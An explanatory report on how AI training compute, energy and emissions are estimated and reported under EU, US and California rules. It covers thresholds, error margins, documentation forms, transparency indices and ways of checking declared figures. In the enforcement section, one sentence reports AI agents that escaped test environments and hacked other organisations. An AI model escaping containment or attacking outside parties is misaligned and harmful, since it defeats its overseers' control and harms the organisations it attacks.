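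Emissions from hardware manufacture are also hard to estimate, because NVIDIA does not publish figures for its GPUs. The 2025 study takes its figure from the BLOOM account, which gives 3,700 kg of CO₂e for a server with eight GPUs, or about 463 kg per GPU. Spread over four years, this comes to 13 grams per GPU-hour if the GPUs are in use continuously, or 26 grams if they are in use only half the time.

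Manufacturing the hardware accounts for a small share of the Allen Institute's total emissions, mainly because electricity in Texas has a high carbon intensity. Per GPU-hour, electricity for Olmo 3 caused about 35 times the emissions of manufacturing, while for the French model Lucie 7B the two were nearly equal. Leaving out manufacturing therefore omits a larger share of the emissions when the grid is cleaner.

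### The architecture search estimate of 2019

In 2019, Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum published one of the first estimates of emissions from training language models. Their largest figure was 284 tonnes of CO₂e, for the neural architecture search that produced Google's Evolved Transformer, a translation model. In a neural architecture search, software tries thousands of model designs to find a good one.

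Google had not published the energy use, so they reconstructed it from the number of training steps. They assumed that the search had trained full-size models, each on eight of NVIDIA's P100 GPUs:

979 million steps × 0.00028 hours × 8 GPUs = 2.19 million GPU-hours

Patterson and colleagues, who included the researchers behind the search, corrected Strubell and colleagues' estimate in 2021. The search used a smaller model than Strubell and colleagues had assumed, which cut the time per step by more than half, and batches an eighth of the size, which needed one GPU instead of eight. Together these differences made the estimate 18.7 times too high. Google also ran the search on its own, faster TPU v2 chips, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.10 rather than the assumed US average of 1.58.

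| Calculation | Chip time | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Strubell and colleagues' estimate | 2.19 million P100-hours | 284 tonnes |
| With the smaller model and batches | 117,000 P100-hours | 15.2 tonnes |
| With Google's chips and data centre | 32,600 TPU-hours | 3.2 tonnes |

The original estimate was therefore 88 times too high. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary details were scattered across Google's paper and easy to miss. Strubell and colleagues' power assumption, however, was too low. They used 189 watts per P100, while Patterson and colleagues measured an average of 271 watts, including the rest of the system.

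*Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022) describes a different mistake in later papers, which took the 284 tonnes estimated for the search as the emissions from training the Evolved Transformer itself. They then equated the emissions from training one model with the lifetime emissions of five cars. But a developer runs such a search once and can then train any number of models with the resulting design.

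Patterson puts the emissions from training the model at 2.4 kg, about 120,000 times less than 284 tonnes. This comparison also has an accounting problem, because the 2.4 kg takes into account Google's purchases of clean energy in Iowa. The 2021 paper gives 14.3 kg for the same training run before counting those purchases. By that figure, the papers overstated the emissions by a factor of about 20,000.

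## What do laws require developers to report about compute?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much compute they used for training, and to notify the European Commission if the total exceeds a threshold. In the United States, laws have mainly used compute to define which developers they cover.

### The two EU thresholds

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it gives no way to measure this. The European Commission's guidelines therefore use training compute as an indicator. The threshold is 10²³ FLOP, and it applies only to models that can generate text or speech, or that can generate images or video from a text prompt.

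A model's abilities take priority over its training compute in deciding whether it is general-purpose. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

Article 51(2) of the Act itself sets the second threshold. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act classifies models that have them as posing systemic risk. Their providers (the companies that put them on the EU market under their own name) must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

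A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its compute. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and the extra obligations apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, based on other criteria.

Some of these rules come from the guidelines, which are not binding on providers. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that ignores them takes a risk.

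| Rule | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²³ FLOP indicates a general-purpose model | Guidelines | Not binding |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities | Article 51(2) | Law |
| Notification within two weeks | Article 52(1) | Law |
| Detailed list of computation to include and exclude | Guidelines, based on recital 111 | Not binding |
| 30% error margin | Guidelines | Not binding |
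| One-third rule for modified models | Guidelines | Not binding |
| Documentation of training compute | Article 53 and Annex XI | Law |
| Model Documentation Form | Code of Practice | Voluntary |

The Act and the guidelines may differ on whether training after a model's release counts toward its cumulative compute. Recital 111 describes cumulative compute as the computation used to improve a model "prior to deployment". In the guidelines, however, the Commission treats all later training by the same provider as part of the same model's life and expects the provider to keep tracking compute after release. A company that released a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later added 1.5 × 10²⁴ would therefore exceed the threshold under the guidelines, but could cite the recital to argue that the later training does not count.

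### When a developer has to notify the Commission

The two weeks begin when the model reaches the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". Developers reserve chips long before they use them, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run starts. The notification should give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describe how the provider estimated it. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still classify the model and can fine the provider.

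In their study, Erben and colleagues set out what a developer knows at each stage of a typical project:

| Stage | Timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Approximate parameter count, maximum available compute |
| Architecture design | 1–3 months before | Model design, amount of training data |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design and training settings |
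| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | Final compute |

The study recommends notification when the developer commits its resources, because the estimate is then reliable and most of the money is still unspent. Its table places this commitment a few days to two weeks before training, but its summary gives one to three weeks in one place and three to four weeks in another. These timings are partly guesswork because AI companies publish little about how they plan their runs.

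If a developer commits its chips only a few days before a training run, the Commission may not hear about the run until after it begins. A developer that commits them five days before the start, for example, could wait until the ninth day of training to notify the Commission. A run on 16,384 H100s would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 20 days at the average speed of Meta's GPUs when training Llama 3.1 405B.

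Some developers may switch from separate training runs to updating a model continuously, so they would not commit to training at a single moment. For these cases, Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer give notice when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

They would also ask for more information than the Commission does, including the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the number format, and the shortest and longest planned training times. They propose a second report after training and a third when the model is final.

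### What the 30% margin means near the threshold

The European Commission accepts any method for estimating compute whose result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% "of the reported estimate". Providers should also document their method, assumptions and uncertainty. The Commission allows this margin because compute is hard to estimate precisely, especially before training is complete.

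Because the 30% refers to the reported figure, the true total can be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 times that figure:

| Reported estimate | Lowest true total | Highest true total | Side of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.29 × 10²⁵ | Either |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.56 × 10²⁵ | Either |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 1.95 × 10²⁵ | Above |

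An estimate just below the threshold is acceptable for a run that used almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Two companies that each used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could estimate 8.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.57 × 10²⁵, and only the second would notify the Commission.

The legal threshold remains 10²⁵ despite the margin, not 1.3 × 10²⁵, because Article 51(2) refers to the computation used and not to the provider's estimate. The guidelines have no special rule for an estimate whose range includes 10²⁵. A provider that arrives at 9.9 × 10²⁴ in good faith does not have to notify the Commission on that basis, but it has to keep monitoring. If it later finds from its logs that it used 1.1 × 10²⁵, it has two weeks to notify. A provider that makes several estimates and reports one because it is the lowest is not using its best judgement.

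### Modified models and the one-third rule

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The European Commission regards such a company as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

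The company may not know the original figure or be able to estimate it. In that case, the guidelines replace it with the relevant threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 10²³ FLOP if it does not. The limit for the modification can then be much lower than a third of the real figure, as two models with published details show:

| Original model | Training compute | One third | Limit if the figure were unknown |
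|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

A developer that keeps its compute secret can create legal obligations for companies that build on its model. For example, a modification using 10²³ FLOP would be far below the limit of a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, but three times the limit that would apply if nobody could estimate that compute.

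The rule can also leave a model above 10²⁵ FLOP without a notification. Suppose the extra 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the earlier example came from another company. That is a sixth of the original 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the second company would not count as a provider. The first company's own total would be below the threshold, so neither company would have to notify the Commission on the basis of compute.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute, and says the rule is mainly for the future. A company that crosses that threshold must document only its own modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the company also takes on the obligations for such models, including notification.

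### The compute fields of the Model Documentation Form

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the compute and time used for training. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The European Commission can prescribe measurement methods in further legislation, but until it does, providers describe their own.

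The *Model Documentation Form*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, gives providers a standard way to record this information. The AI Office gets more precise figures than national authorities do, and companies that build on the model get very little:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
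| Method of measuring compute | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days, one significant figure | Range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | Range, such as 100–500 billion | Same range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Compute for a sample task after training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

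(The numbers of significant figures are minimums. The form also has fields for energy.)

The AI Office and national authorities receive the form only on request. The AI Office has to state the legal basis and purpose of its request and ask only for the items it strictly needs. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. Confidentiality rules protect the answers, so the form does not make compute figures public.

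As the last column of the table shows, the form gives a company that wants to modify a model only a range for the number of parameters. The company needs to know the original training compute to apply the one-third rule, so it has to rely on whatever the provider publishes, estimate the figure or use the lower limit.

Some of the fields are also imprecise. A provider could report the order of magnitude of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP as either 10²⁴ or 10²⁵, and the form does not specify which. Chip-days are reported to one significant figure, so 149,000 can become 100,000, a reduction of a third. The form has a field for total parameters but none for active parameters, which are needed to apply 6ND to a mixture-of-experts model.

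### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict or recall them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can be fined for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*) or for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It could therefore be fined for giving the AI Office a false compute figure, even if its model broke no other rule.

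In late August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers. Cornelißen reports that some requests were about safety and security, and others were about copyright and transparency. The transparency requests could cover technical documentation, but the Commission's public statements do not mention compute.

The best-known cases concern security incidents. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies.

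*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society organisations ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. They object that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028, but Cornelißen notes that the rules for general-purpose models already apply. The postponement does not affect the 10²⁵ threshold. In May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the original version from July 2025.

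### The United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first federal reporting requirement based on training compute. It applied to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Developers had to tell the government about their training activities, security measures and the results of safety tests.

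The order did not specify which stages of training counted or how to estimate the total. It also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, without specifying a number format. About 101,000 H100s reach that speed at their BF16 peak, or half as many at their FP8 peak. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to define a frontier model. It is more specific about what to count. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The law does not specify how to treat synthetic data, teacher models or discarded samples, and it has no error margin. It also has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule, so it is unclear whether a company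 that fine-tunes another developer's model has to include the compute used to train the original.

SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish information about each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. Developers have to work out whether a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations, but they do not have to publish the figure, so the public may never see the calculation.

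New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The act set a threshold of 10²⁶ "computational operations", with a second condition that the compute cost more than $100 million. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million, which addresses part of the distillation loophole that Casper and colleagues describe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

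According to a legal commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), US states are moving towards regulating the training process as well as the finished model. The commentary cites SB 53's rule on further training and an Illinois law that names development as a trigger. But the main disclosure duties in these laws still begin when a developer deploys a model.

The US threshold is ten times the EU's, so Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the EU threshold and below the US one. The US definitions also count integer operations, while Article 51(2) mentions only floating-point operations. Read literally, the EU threshold would exclude integer arithmetic, even if it worked just as well for training.

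No federal law has replaced the reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would use the order's threshold of 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to decide which systems developers must submit for federal evaluation.

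## What rules and standards apply to energy reporting?

The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for general-purpose models to cover energy as well as compute. Annex XI lists the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A developer who doesn't know the consumption may estimate it from the computational resources used.

The annex gives no method for doing that. For Llama 3.1 405B, the estimates above range from 7.5 GWh, based on the H100's peak efficiency, to 41.7 GWh for the whole data centre, and the annex does not rule out the lowest figure.

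It is also unclear whether the duty covers only training. The annex lists energy under information about the development process, which suggests only training counts, but "energy consumption of the model" could include inference (running the finished model). Ebert and colleagues regard the exclusion of inference as a gap in the Act and propose an interpretation that would include it. MLex's news summary *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the duty as covering both training and operation.

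### The energy fields of the Model Documentation Form

The *Model Documentation Form* has two fields for energy. In the first, the developer enters the measured or estimated energy used for training, in megawatt-hours and to at least two significant figures. In the second, the developer describes how they measured or estimated it. The recommended length is 100 words. The form has no field for the energy used for inference.

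The form does not list the stages of training that the energy figure should include. Ebert and colleagues cite figures of 7,571 kWh for fine-tuning BLOOMZ-7B, a small relative of BLOOM, and 51,686 kWh for the original training. Leaving out the fine-tuning would lower the total by about 13%. Leaving out experiments can lower it by far more, as it would for Olmo 3.

The AI Office and national authorities can see both energy fields on request, but companies that build on the model and the public cannot.

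National authorities receive the energy figure to two significant figures but the training compute only to its order of magnitude. They could therefore use the energy to work out the compute more precisely. Suppose an authority reads that a model took 22,000 MWh, and that the developer multiplied H100-hours by 0.7 kW. At 30–40% utilisation, an H100 performs 1.5–2.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per kilowatt-hour, so the training compute was probably between 3.4 × 10²⁵ and 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (These are roughly the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵.)

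A developer can also enter "N/A" if a compute or hardware provider has withheld information critical for an estimate, but it must then state what type of information is missing. The Green Software Foundation, which develops standards for measuring software emissions, calls this a loophole in *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026).

The size of the loophole depends on what counts as critical. A company that rents GPUs usually knows how many hours it paid for, and the chips' rated power is public. If it doesn't know the data centre's PUE, it can assume a typical value and will rarely be wrong by more than about a third. A developer with its own GPU-hour records therefore has little reason to enter "N/A", but this isn't stated on the form.

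### The Commission's unfinished measurement method

Article 53(5) of the Act lets the European Commission set measurement methods through delegated acts, a type of secondary legislation, with the aim of "comparable and verifiable documentation" (myctrl.tools, *Article 53.5*). In November 2024, an AI Office official said the Commission could put a method in a delegated act once it had one (Euronews, 2024). The Commission had also asked standards bodies to look for a method, partly because measuring is expensive for companies.

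From April to 15 May 2026, the Commission consulted developers and others for a study on energy-efficient AI. The study is meant to inform a measurement framework for the Act and the design of a possible energy and emissions label, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. It covers the computational resources, electricity and hardware used for both training and inference. However, the Act gives the Commission no legal basis for a label, as MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* points out.

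Article 40 of the Act provides a second route to a common method, through European standards. The passage quoted by the French regulator Arcep (2025) calls for standards on reporting and documentation to reduce the energy use of high-risk AI systems over their lifecycle. For general-purpose models, it mentions only "energy-efficient development". The Commission must report on progress by August 2028, so a common standard could be years away.

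### Data centre reporting in the EU

Separate EU rules already require measured electricity figures, but for data centres rather than models. Ebert and colleagues describe how the Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 delegated regulation apply to data centres whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW. Operators report their energy and water use, waste heat and renewable energy use every year. They normally measure the computing equipment's electricity at the uninterruptible power supply.

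The Commission chose this position because many operators rent out space for other companies' servers and have no access to the machines to take readings. The resulting figure covers every customer in the building. An operator can use it to calculate PUE, but not to determine how much electricity a particular training run used.

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 goes further, lowering the size threshold to 300 kW and requiring operators to tell each customer once a year how much energy that customer's equipment used. A developer that trains in a German data centre should therefore have a measured figure, which makes an "N/A" on the EU form harder to justify. The developer would still have to divide the annual figure among its training runs, experiments and other work.

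### What the technical standards measure

None of the main standards produces the number that the EU form asks for, which is the total electricity used to train one model.

| Standard | What it measures | Does it cover training? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 21031 (Software Carbon Intensity) | Emissions per unit of work done by software | If the user includes it |
| Software Carbon Intensity for AI, provider version | Emissions per FLOP, training token or parameter | Yes, with data preparation and testing |
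| Software Carbon Intensity for AI, consumer version | Emissions per unit of use, such as a token or an image | No |
| EN 50600-4-2, a European standard | A data centre's PUE | Only as an overhead factor |
| MLPerf Power | Energy a computer system uses on a standard task | Only for the benchmark's own tasks |

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks for AI hardware, publishes MLPerf Power. Every participant runs the same task, so readers can use the results to compare how much energy each system needs for it, but not to find out how much electricity a developer used to train its own model, with its own data and interruptions.

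Software Carbon Intensity, which became an ISO standard in 2024, has this formula:

SCI = (E × I + M) ÷ R

- E is the energy the software uses, in kWh, including hardware that is reserved but idle.
- I is the carbon intensity of the local grid.
- M is the software's share of the emissions from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware.
- R is the unit of work, such as one training token.

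To calculate M, the user multiplies the total emissions from the hardware by the share of the hardware's lifetime reserved for the software and by the share of the machine the software used. The standard does not let companies subtract carbon offsets.

For example, the main training stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took 1.05 million GPU-hours, and the electricity caused about 472 tonnes of emissions. Manufacturing the hardware adds about 14 tonnes, at 13 grams per GPU-hour, for a total of about 486 tonnes. The table shows the result in each of the three units for developers, and how it would change if the same model were trained on twice as many tokens.

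| Measure | 5.5 trillion tokens | 11 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total emissions | 486 tonnes | 972 tonnes |
| Per 10¹⁸ FLOP | 460 g | 460 g |
| Per million training tokens | 88 g | 88 g |
| Per million parameters | 15 kg | 30 kg |

The longer run emits twice as much, but two of the three scores stay the same. The scores measure efficiency, so a reader who wants total emissions also needs the number of FLOP, tokens or parameters. Developers may choose any of the three units. For a mixture-of-experts model, the score per parameter also depends on whether they count total or active parameters. DeepSeek-V3's would be 18 times lower with total parameters than with active ones. The Green Software Foundation asks developers to distinguish the two.

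A full score under the provider version would be higher than the one in the table because that version also covers planning, data collection, synthetic data and evaluation.

The foundation argues that developers should report carbon because energy use alone doesn't show the large differences between grids. By its figures, a training run of 1,000 MWh emits about 20 tonnes in Sweden and 700 in Poland. It also gives arguments against its own standard: energy is easier to measure and verify, emissions depend on which carbon intensity a company uses, and manufacturers rarely publish data on their hardware. Nobody has to check the scores independently.

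A developer needs the kilowatt-hours to calculate the emissions, so publishing them with the score would take little extra work. Someone who has only the score cannot calculate the energy without knowing the carbon intensity of the electricity (I), the hardware's embodied emissions (M) and the functional unit (R).

### California's emissions law

California's SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in the state to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The first reports were due on 10 November 2026. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) says the law covers about 2,500 firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had published a carbon report before.

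One day before the deadline, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a request by business groups to block the law. *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the court allowed California to require reports on Scope 1 emissions, which come from sources a company owns or controls, and Scope 2 emissions, which come from the energy it buys. The court accepted that investors have an interest in accurate data on both.

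The court found that requiring companies to report Scope 3 emissions from 2027 probably violates their right to free speech. Scope 3 covers a company's indirect emissions other than those from the energy it buys, such as its suppliers' emissions. A company would have to collect this data from its suppliers or rely on industry averages, and the court considered neither accurate enough to justify compelling the company to report.

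This part of the ruling matters for AI training because many developers rent their chips:

| Source of emissions from training | Usual category for the developer |
|---|---|
| Gas turbines the developer runs at its own data centre | Scope 1 |
| Electricity the developer buys for its own data centre | Scope 2 |
| Electricity a cloud company buys for GPUs the developer rents | Scope 3 |
| Manufacture of the GPUs | Scope 3 |

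A developer that trains entirely on rented GPUs could comply with the law while reporting almost none of the emissions from training. The cloud company may have to report the electricity under its own Scope 2, but as part of a total that includes its other customers' use.

The ruling is preliminary. A lower court still has to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the Scope 3 rules. If the court decides it can't, California probably won't be able to enforce any of the law. For now, companies covered by the law must still report Scope 1 and 2 emissions, as WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) confirms.

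### The UN initiative

In June 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, which covers energy, water and land. He called on the leading AI companies to measure and report the environmental impact of their data centres and to run them entirely on renewable energy by 2030. The initiative is voluntary, according to PYMNTS's *UN Pushes for Greater Transparency on AI’s Environmental Footprint* (2026). Because it concerns data centres, a company could take part without giving a figure for any model.

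### Why a company total gives no figure for one model

Raimonde and Maxwell (2026) point out in *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street* that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have reported their total emissions for years. These totals include emissions from offices, ordinary cloud services, AI models in use and every model in training. Eric Masanet, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that most or all technology industry sustainability reports have no separate entry for AI.

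To get from a company total to one model, a reader would need to know:

1. the share of the company's electricity that went to AI
2. the share of that electricity that went to training and not to inference
3. the share of the training electricity that went to this model, including or excluding experiments
4. the carbon intensity at the data centres where the training took place

A company's annual total gives none of these. It also covers a fixed 12 months, while a training run may begin in one year and end in the next. If the company reports market-based emissions, its electricity may count as zero, in which case the total doesn't reflect the run.

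Readers can mistake even a single project's total for the emissions of its final training runs. For Olmo 3, the project's emissions were 6.6 times those of the final runs.

### What developers disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on how much they publish about their main models. The third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, covers 13 companies and 100 yes-or-no indicators. Nine indicators concern compute and its effects:

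- compute for the final training run
- compute including research and development
- length of the final run
- amount and type of hardware
- compute provider
- energy
- carbon emissions
- water
- division of compute between teams

The compute provider is the only detail that is widely known, with nine of the 13 companies naming theirs. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), ten of the companies publish nothing about energy, carbon or water: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The other three, IBM, Meta and Writer, publish something about at least one of these topics.

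A developer can earn a point on the index without publishing a number, either by stating that its cloud provider holds the information and naming the provider or, in most cases, by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. Fewer than three companies may therefore publish an energy figure.

The average total score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of this fall may reflect stricter scoring, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. But some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave its training compute as 6 × 10²³ FLOP, its energy use as 570,000–760,000 kWh and its emissions as 2–300 tonnes. In 2025 it published none of these figures, although it still had one of the three highest overall scores. Of the companies contacted for the index, 74% agreed to submit a report in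 2024, but only 30% did in 2025.

The index covered the companies' main models as of May 2025, so it predates the current ones. There is little sign of improvement since. In September 2026, Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) found that no AI company had published a comparison of its models' energy use. The article describes a dashboard from the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, that estimates the energy commercial models use to answer queries. The company's chief executive hopes that developers who disagree with the estimates will respond with their own data.

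### Arguments for secrecy and for disclosure

Developers rarely explain publicly why they withhold energy figures, but several companies told Wan and colleagues why they did not take part in the index. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses, and a third said it was too busy. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the results, because the three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses.

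Commercial secrecy is a better argument against disclosure. Someone who knows the energy used and the type of chip can estimate the training compute, as in the example of the 22,000 MWh run. Competitors could use that estimate to judge how much a developer spent or how efficient its methods are. Developers may also have promised a cloud company not to reveal details of its data centres.

Publishing a range instead of an exact figure can reduce the commercial risk of disclosure. The energy range that AI21 Labs published in 2024 was narrow enough to compare with other models, but the upper end of its emissions range was 150 times the lower end, too wide for a useful comparison. Meta published GPU-hours, power and emissions for Llama 3.1 405B, so at least one large developer has considered the risk acceptable.

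A second objection is that figures calculated by different methods can lead readers to make false comparisons. The Apertus and Olmo 3 totals show this problem, which is a reason to publish the method along with the figure. If developers publish no figures, outsiders have to guess, and they can be far off, as with the 2019 estimate for Google's architecture search.

Supporters of disclosure expect it to change how companies behave. Mary Nichols, a former chair of California's air quality regulator, told Marketplace that public data would pressure companies to reduce their emissions. Local communities and grid operators also need to know how much electricity data centres will use, though a figure for each site is more useful to them than one for each model. Figures for individual models mainly help customers choose between models and help researchers study how the energy used for training is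 changing.

Hannah Ritchie, a researcher at Our World in Data, argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026) that disclosure could start with compute. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for more openness, and Ritchie argues that their companies already know each model's training compute and could publish it immediately. Outsiders could then estimate the energy too, though only roughly.

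## Can a reported compute figure be checked?

A regulator that wants to check compute figures has to confirm the figures developers declare and also find large training runs that nobody has declared. These tasks need different methods because a developer's records are no help with a run the regulator doesn't know about.

### Comparing two estimates of a declared run

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both an architecture-based and a hardware-based estimate. The regulator can then compare them, and their annex combines the two into one figure with the harmonic mean:

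harmonic mean = 2AB ÷ (A + B)

A and B are the two estimates. The table applies the rule to Llama 3.1 405B, with an assumed utilisation of 40%.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture-based estimate, A | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Hardware-based estimate, B | 30.84 million × 3,600 s × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 40% | 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Harmonic mean | 2 × 3.8 × 4.4 ÷ (3.8 + 4.4), in units of 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

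The ordinary (arithmetic) mean is also 4.1 × 10²⁵ because the estimates are close. The type of average matters a great deal only when they are far apart. In the next table, the lower estimate is always 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Higher estimate | Ratio | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 × 10²⁵ | 2 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 × 10²⁴ |
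| 5 × 10²⁵ | 10 | 9.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 100 | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

The harmonic mean of two estimates is always less than twice the lower one, so in this example it stays below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP however high the other estimate is. An estimate that is much too high therefore has a limited effect on the mean, but one that is much too low can pull it far below the true figure. Since the regulator's main concern is under-reporting, it should investigate a large gap between the estimates before averaging them.

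Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the developer has broken the reporting rules. They would also let the regulator ask for the inputs behind each estimate. But a large gap can arise without any violation, for example when the GPU-hours include work that 6ND leaves out. This may partly explain the tenfold gap for Llama 3.2 1B.

Close agreement doesn't prove that a figure is right either. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, so the comparison is too imprecise to settle a case near the threshold. Both estimates also rely on what the developer discloses. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect fraudulent reports, because the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to verify a figure directly.

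The regulator could make a third estimate by converting electricity use into GPU-hours. This adds evidence only if someone metered the electricity. Meta's energy figure for Llama 3.1 405B would add nothing, because Meta calculated it from the GPU-hours.

The European Commission can already request the documents needed for such comparisons, but staff time may be a constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before its enforcement powers took effect.

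### Records held by cloud providers

Many developers rent their GPUs, so the cloud company has its own records of the training run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examines what these records contain, using privacy policies, public data and interviews with providers.

| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes |
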